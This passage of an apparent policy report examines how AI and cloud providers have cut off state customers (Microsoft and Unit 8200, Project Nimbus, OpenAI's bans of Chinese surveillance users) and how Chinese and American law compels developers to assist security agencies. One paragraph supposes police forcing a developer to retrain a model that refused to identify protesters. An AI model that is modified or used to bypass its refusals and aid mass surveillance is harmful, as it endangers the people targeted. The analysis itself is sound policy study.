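Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. It relied on its standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith presented the decision as an ordinary commercial one: "Microsoft is not a government or a country. We are a company." *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft's final account of the affair, adds that the ministry had a chance to show that it was complying with the terms. The company has not publicly confirmed what was in the recordings or whether the military used them to choose targets.

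The ministry kept most of its other Microsoft services, including ordinary software, cloud computing, AI translation and cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) published a letter in which several rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend everything that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military. A narrow cut-off spares services that few people object to, such as cybersecurity. But the ministry could try to rebuild part of the system under another subscription, and Microsoft would probably again find out only if someone reported it.

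### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and about seven weeks before the cut-off. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reports that, according to military officials, the unit had backed up its data in time and lost nothing.

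That assurance now looks too strong. US prosecutors have charged Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan, over the 7 October attacks, and their evidence includes copies of six recordings of his calls from that day. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had told the FBI that Israeli authorities had had no access to the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi asked the court to halt the authentication of the copies, but it had not ruled by the time of the report. The copies may still be usable.

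The cut-off therefore did Israel some harm, but part of that harm was to a criminal case that most people would want the authorities to pursue. A provider that still holds the files after a cut-off could reduce this harm by releasing individual recordings under a court order.

### Staff, investors and European law

Microsoft employees had campaigned against the company's Israeli military contracts since at least 2024 under the name No Azure for Apartheid. An engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May 2025. In July, sixty investors who together held only $80 million of Microsoft's shares asked the company to review how it monitored customers' misuse of AI. In August, workers, former workers and local activists camped at the headquarters near Seattle, and protesters occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired two employees over the occupation.

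The cut-off came after people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence had talked to journalists, and their information probably achieved more than the protests did. Staff complaints had helped bring about the first review, but it cleared the company. The protests were not enough on their own, though they may have made it harder for Microsoft to dismiss the August report.

The servers' location in Europe also gave Microsoft a reason to act. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead courts to restrict cloud services to Israel. An Irish civil liberties group later complained to the Irish data regulator that Microsoft had processed the Palestinians' data unlawfully, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. European regulators would have had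 a weaker claim over the archive if it had been in Israel.

### Microsoft after the cut-off

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales office, Alon Haimovich, left the company. Several governance managers also left, and Microsoft put the office under its French branch. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that investigators from headquarters had questioned whether Haimovich's office had been open about the defence ministry's use of Azure, and had found other uses by the ministry that Microsoft considered breaches. The company declined to comment.

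Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June with its findings unchanged. It promised more thorough checks before national security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply, and better guidance for staff. It will also change how it handles employees with foreign security clearances. That change addresses an important cause of the failure, because employees with these clearances may not be free to tell the company what a customer is doing.

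None of these changes lets Microsoft inspect a customer's files, so a new channel that lets employees report concerns anonymously may be the most useful reform, if employees trust it.

In December 2025 Microsoft's shareholders rejected a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Protesters were still calling for Microsoft to end its Israeli military ties in August 2026, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). The ministry's contract comes up for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes expected the new contract to be smaller because defence units had already moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google.

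### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google supply Israel's government under Project Nimbus, a 2021 cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion. The contract prompted the 2024 staff protest at Google. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished investigation by +972 Magazine and its partners, describes leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the agreement.

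According to those documents, Amazon and Google are not allowed to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service. If Unit 8200 did move its archive to Amazon, Amazon might break its contract by doing what Microsoft did.

The documents also describe a secret signal for cases where a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company would make a small payment to the Israeli government, with the amount based on the foreign country's telephone code. For the United States, whose code is +1, it would pay 1,000 shekels. This would make it harder for a foreign court to investigate Israel's use of the cloud without Israel finding out.

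Google and Amazon both denied evading legal orders, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT Google Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*. Google added that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Even if that is true, a policy offers weak protection when the company has promised not to enforce it. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote to both companies about their human rights commitments, but neither gave a substantive answer.

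Israel had a legitimate reason to want some protection against being cut off. Government offices need to keep working, and a foreign company could face pressure from protesters, investors or its own government to end their service. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum addresses a similar fear in the United States. But a long notice period would protect tax and health records without forcing Amazon to host a whole population's phone calls.

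Leaked documents have since indicated that the Israeli military uploaded 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians with face recognition, according to the Guardian investigation summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The upload was not a response to Microsoft's cut-off, which came well after it. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool* says it is unclear whether the system ever became operational.

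Amazon replied that it cannot see what customers run on its cloud (任, 2026, *以色列将350万张照片上传至云平台，通过人脸追踪巴勒斯坦人*). Microsoft found evidence in its own business records, without looking at its customer's content, after journalists told it where to look. Amazon could presumably do the same.

### Amazon and NSO Group

In July 2021 researchers at Amnesty International reported that NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells the phone spyware Pegasus to governments, was using an Amazon service to help deliver the spyware. Amazon shut down the accounts and infrastructure involved almost immediately.

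NSO is a private company, so Amazon did not have to confront a government directly. The researchers had found parts of NSO's network at other hosting companies, and NSO went on selling Pegasus. That November, the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO, which probably hurt the company more than Amazon's action did.

### OpenAI's account bans

OpenAI has used its own monitoring to find and ban several groups of ChatGPT users whom it linked to Chinese surveillance. In February 2025, it reported that some users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that searched Western social media for protests about China. The users said they sent the results to Chinese authorities. That October, it described a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal to track Uyghurs by comparing transport bookings with police records.

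In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning an account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT had refused to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The user later asked it to edit reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI could discover these uses because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers and examines suspicious conversations, whereas Microsoft had promised not to examine its customers' files. But the users mainly asked ChatGPT for help with code, proposals and paperwork, so losing it did not shut down a surveillance system. The tool for monitoring protests appeared to run on Meta's open-weight Llama, which OpenAI could not switch off. OpenAI's reports may have done more good than the loss of access, because they gave outsiders a rare view of the projects.

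### The conditions for an effective cut-off

These cases suggest that a cut-off stops a use only if someone discovers the use, the terms let the provider act, the customer has little power over the provider, and no substitute is readily available.

| Case | Who discovered the use | Did the terms allow a cut-off? | Customer's power over the provider | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Journalists with inside sources | Yes | Limited | Reportedly Amazon |
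| Amazon, Google and Israel (Nimbus) | Journalists with leaked documents | Reportedly not | Considerable, through the contract | Other clouds, though moving would take time |
| Amazon and NSO Group | Amnesty International | Yes | Little | Other hosting companies |
| OpenAI and Chinese users | OpenAI | Yes | Little | Other models, including open-weight ones |

Every cut-off began with the discovery of a breach, and OpenAI was the only provider to make that discovery itself. A press report alerts the customer as well as the provider. Unit 8200 began moving its data while Microsoft was still deciding what to investigate. A provider that found a breach itself could act before the customer had time to prepare, although it would have less chance to hear the customer's side.

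Contract terms probably matter a good deal. Amazon acted against NSO within about a day, but it does not appear to have restricted the Israeli military after the reports about the photographs. The Nimbus terms could explain the difference, but so could the customer's importance or the weaker evidence, and Amazon has not said which. Microsoft had no such contract with Israel and could act under its ordinary terms.

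**The customer's power** over Microsoft was small. Microsoft had expected hundreds of millions of dollars from Unit 8200 over five years, less than 0.1% of its revenue over such a period. Israel also could not shut Microsoft out of the company's main markets. The US government has much more power over an American company, as Anthropic's case shows. Anthropic kept its limits anyway, so a powerful customer can impose heavy penalties for a refusal without always preventing it. But none of the providers in the table cut off its own government.

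**The lack of a substitute** is the condition that none of the three completed cut-offs met. Unit 8200 apparently had Amazon, NSO had other hosts, and the users OpenAI banned could turn to other models. Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink to Crimea had a much greater effect because Ukraine had nothing comparable. Even without another cloud company, Unit 8200 might have managed on its own equipment. One source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have been significantly cheaper than using Microsoft's, though others said the military's existing servers could not hold everything.

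Frequent cut-offs could also make substitutes more common. In *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) welcomes technology companies as a check on surveillance when courts and internal watchdogs defer to security agencies. But he warns that the agencies may respond by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones. They would then keep their archives on machines where no provider could find or stop misuse.

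Berger wants companies to publish clear policies on what they will stop, which would let state customers plan for the limits instead of fearing an arbitrary shutdown. In the Israeli case, a published rule would have been more effective if Amazon and Google had also kept the right to enforce it, because Unit 8200 would have had fewer places to move the recordings.

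## Chinese developers' legal duty to assist state security

Chinese law requires companies to help the police and the intelligence agencies, and none of the main statutes makes an exception for a supplier's usage policy. A Chinese developer can write limits into its terms, but it has no recognised right to enforce them against a state security agency in the way that Microsoft enforced its terms against Unit 8200. Scholars disagree about how far the duty extends. The state can also use many Chinese models without invoking this duty, because the models are free to download.

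### What the statutes require

The broadest duty is in the National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017. Article 7 of the official text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand "necessary" help. These agencies include the state security agencies and the intelligence branches of the police and the armed forces.

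Intelligence officers who have approval and show identification may enter restricted premises, question people, and read or take files and materials. They may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but must return them and compensate for any loss. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. The law does not specify whether declining a request counts as obstruction.

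The Cybersecurity Law applies to fewer people but is clearer about what they must do. Article 30 requires "network operators" to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes. Anyone who provides services over a network counts as a network operator, so the law covers a company that runs a chatbot. The quoted wording comes from *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

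This duty was in Article 28 of China's Cybersecurity Law until an amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment added an article on AI, in which the state promises to support research, training data and computing power, as the Library of Congress's *China* (2026) explains. It left network operators' obligations unchanged, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

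Article 35 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires police and state security agencies to go through a strict approval procedure when they demand data. The organisations and individuals concerned must then cooperate. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* described an almost identical clause in the draft as a possible step towards limiting the National Intelligence Law. That may be too hopeful, since the clause does not require a judge's approval.

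Article 40 of the same law would make misuse harder to detect. It bars a company that stores or processes data for a state body from retaining, using or divulging that data without authorisation (China Daily, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). A developer that hosted a model for a ministry would therefore probably need the ministry's permission to search its prompts for forbidden uses.

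The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, requires internet companies to assist investigations of spying and forbids people who have relevant information from withholding it. It defines spying broadly enough to include stealing or illegally providing documents and data related to national security, even if they are not state secrets (China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023)).

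| Law | Who must help | Who can ask | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 7 and 14 | Every organisation and citizen | State security, police and military intelligence | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Network operators | Police and state security | In the 2016 version, a fine of up to 500,000 yuan |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Organisations and individuals concerned | Police and state security | A fine of up to 500,000 yuan |
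| Counter-Espionage Law | Anyone with relevant information; internet companies | State security | For data, the same fine; up to 10 days' detention for deliberate obstruction |

At 2026 exchange rates, 500,000 yuan is about $74,000. The responsible managers can also be fined up to 100,000 yuan each. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law rewrote several penalty articles, so the amount in that law may have changed.

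Suppose police in a Chinese city want a developer's help to identify everyone who attended two demonstrations. The National Intelligence Law may not apply, because Article 11 describes the agencies' task as collecting intelligence on harmful acts that involve foreigners. The police could claim that foreigners had encouraged the protests, or they could rely on Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law, which would only require them to be investigating a crime, whether or not foreigners were involved. Organising an unauthorised demonstration can be a crime.

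The developer would then have to provide whatever technical support the police could lawfully demand. The law does not define technical support, so it is unclear whether the developer would have to train a new model if its existing one refused to list the protesters. A usage policy that forbade the work would not be a legal defence.

### Rules written for AI

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, separately require companies that offer models to the Chinese public to assist regulators. These companies must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them the technical help and data they need. When users break the law with a company's service, the company must act against them, keep records and report to the authorities. The rules do not cover models never offered to the public, so they probably do not apply to a version made only for the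 military.

The same rules oblige companies to prevent some outputs, such as text that incites people to subvert state power. This is partly why Chinese developers train their models to refuse political requests. These refusals protect the government from its critics. An anti-concentration limit, by contrast, is meant to protect those critics by restricting how rulers use AI, and a country can have heavily restricted models without one.

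On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. China still has no unified national statute on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted. No official draft appears to have followed by early December, so it is not known whether the law will mention assistance to state security. Another duty to assist would probably change little, since existing statutes already cover AI companies. There is no sign that the government plans a right to refuse, which would change much more.

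### How far the duties reach

Many Western readers interpret these laws as imposing an almost unlimited duty to assist. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw a shift from defending China against foreign spies to helping Chinese ones. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that the laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies to assist Chinese intelligence (NCSC, 2023).

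Other scholars emphasise the limits in the text. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, has argued that Article 7 permits only defensive work, not pre-emptive spying. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, wrote in 2024 that it is far from clear that the article was meant to make people gather information. He pointed out that the article has no penalty of its own and the law punishes only obstruction. The phrase "in accordance with law" might also make the duty subject to other statutes, such as the one that protects personal information.

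The National Intelligence Law requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights, forbids them to leak trade secrets or personal information, and gives people a right to report abuses. Daum is probably right that Article 7 is a general statement of duty rather than an order to spy. But Article 14 lets an agency make a specific demand, and the agency will normally be the first to decide whether that demand is lawful. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause has the same problem, though an American supplier has a better chance of getting an independent judge to review the decision.

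Daum argues more broadly that a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services whatever the statute said, so its wording matters less than people suppose. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, made a similar argument in 2019 about Huawei, the telecoms company. He thought the important question was whether the law could stop the party and the government from getting the help they wanted, and he saw no reason to think it could.

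Carlsson's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a brief for a Swedish research centre, concludes that China's intelligence law confirmed an existing practice that rests more on power and custom than on any statute. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* agrees that these laws formalise what the state already did. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* says the intelligence law makes clear that the agencies support Communist Party rule.

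The small fines also suggest that companies fear other government action more than the statutes. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, which was set to be the largest in history, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. The next year they fined Alibaba, which Ma also co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, more than 36,000 times the maximum fine for withholding data from the police. Neither case was about helping state security, but the managers of an AI company would surely consider them if an intelligence officer asked for help.

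Chinese companies sometimes resist officials. In 2019 Alibaba and Tencent reportedly refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. This shows that a large company can bargain with parts of the government, at least for a while. But a dispute with the Ministry of State Security is much more dangerous than one with a financial regulator over commercial data, and the company could not safely tell the public about it.

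### Companies and users outside China

Another disagreement is over whether the duty applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to the US telecoms regulator, arguing that the intelligence law does not cover its foreign subsidiaries or their employees outside China. The Financial Times reported that a Chinese vice-minister, Zhang Yesui, acknowledged the duty to assist but said that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" when abroad.

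Carlsson reads the law more broadly. A May 2017 draft listed the bodies it would cover, including companies, political parties and social organisations. The final text refers only to "organisations", which she thinks was a deliberate choice to cover every type. On her reading, the law applies to a foreign company's branch in China but not to the foreign parent. A Chinese parent could be told to make its foreign subsidiaries cooperate, and could make this easier by appointing Chinese citizens to run them. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling also concluded in 2019 that the law could cover such subsidiaries, though it worked from an English translation and did not interpret the text as a Chinese court would.

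For AI, where the data is stored probably matters more than the subsidiary's nationality. DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores users' information on servers in China, where the police can demand it under Chinese law. Someone who runs a DeepSeek model on their own computer avoids this, because their prompts never reach the company.

### Military and police use of Chinese models

A Chinese agency that wants a model may compel the developer's help, but it can also buy the model or download it. Compulsion is usually unnecessary when the contract is profitable. The intelligence law allows agencies to set up cooperative relationships with companies and commission work from them. Chinese companies such as iFlytek and SenseTime had been selling speech and face recognition to police for years before current language models existed.

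Most of the public evidence concerns purchases and downloads. In October 2025 Reuters described a review of research papers, patents and procurement records that found a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat-support tasks on its own. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

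This evidence shows strong interest, but a tender only describes what a customer wants, and researchers and arms makers have reasons to exaggerate their results. The evidence also doesn't show that DeepSeek helped, since a contractor can download the model and name it in a bid without the company's knowledge.

Some military uses are ordinary. In March 2025 a military hospital in Wuhan said it had installed a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 model to suggest treatment plans to doctors, with all the data kept on local servers. The only R1 version DeepSeek had published at that size was built on Meta's Llama, so the hospital was probably using a partly American model.

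Evidence about the police is more limited. Several Chinese police forces announced in 2025 that they had connected DeepSeek to their systems, often for paperwork such as summarising cases. OpenAI's reports on banned Chinese accounts suggest more troubling ambitions, including the proposal to track Uyghurs, but those users were using an American chatbot. This evidence does not show how often police use Chinese models for surveillance.

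American officials have made stronger claims. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the armed forces and the defence industry. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military target the United States and gave it access to customers' data. Alibaba called the claims completely false.

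The public cannot check the most serious allegations, because the officials did not release the intelligence behind them. The procurement records are better evidence, but they do not show that the developer helped willingly. A company's denial is not conclusive either, since Article 7 would oblige it to keep any help for the intelligence agencies secret. Both compelled and voluntary help could be much more common than the public record suggests.

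### Licences that forbid military use

DeepSeek's licence for the models it published in 2024 prohibited using them "for military use in any way". In January 2025 it released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what the model is used for. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models under another permissive licence, Apache 2.0. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained its change of licence as a decision about the military, and developers often choose these licences because businesses know and trust them.

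The old ban would have been very hard to enforce anyway, and suing the Chinese army over a licence would have been hopeless. Foreign developers have the same problem. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese armed forces was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not take the model back.

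This makes the duty to assist less important to the Chinese state. An agency with its own engineers can adapt a downloaded model itself, so it would need the developer mainly for things it can't download, such as users' conversations, an unreleased model or help from the developer's engineers. The duty would matter more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models.

### American powers to compel companies

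American law can also force companies to assist national security agencies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government direct a communications provider to help it collect a foreigner's messages. A special court approves the programme's general rules each year, but not each target. The provider must keep the surveillance secret. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires an American provider served with a valid order to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Critics fear that Chinese law reaches foreign subsidiaries in much the same way.

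The main difference is that the company can contest the demand before an independent judge. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with directives issued under a temporary law that preceded Section 702. It argued in the secret court that they violated its users' constitutional rights. It lost there and on appeal, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013, and most of the documents came out in 2014.

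This protection can be limited, as in Yahoo's case, where users could not know about a dispute over their own messages. But Yahoo was not punished for making its argument, and the published rulings later informed a public debate about the law. A provider that receives a Section 702 directive can similarly ask the court to modify it or set it aside. There is no known comparable case of a Chinese AI developer challenging a state security demand in court.

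The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, could require more of a developer than surveillance law does. Wilfully disobeying an order under the Act is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, which on paper is harsher than some of the Chinese penalties. However, the company would usually know what the government had ordered, could make the order public unless the details were classified, and could ask a federal court whether the Act allowed it.

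American courts have sometimes ruled against the government on such questions, even in wartime. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize the mills, so he returned them. Anthropic's lawsuits show that companies can still challenge the government in court, although its loss in the D.C. Circuit shows that judges may defer to the Pentagon.

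Chinese law provides some remedies. A company penalized under the Counter-Espionage Law can ask for an official review and then sue. Under the National Intelligence Law, people can report an agency that exceeds its powers, and the body that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and report the result. These procedures may help against a corrupt or careless officer, but they are much less useful against a demand the leadership supports. Chinese courts work under the Communist Party's leadership, and complainants have no independent press or opposition party to turn to.

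A Chinese developer that objects to a use therefore has to act earlier and more quietly. It can avoid storing some data, such as conversations, so that it cannot hand them over later, though Chinese rules require it to keep some records. Its managers can tell officials that a task is technically impossible, or assign it to their least enthusiastic engineers. An outsider could rarely tell such resistance from ordinary delay.
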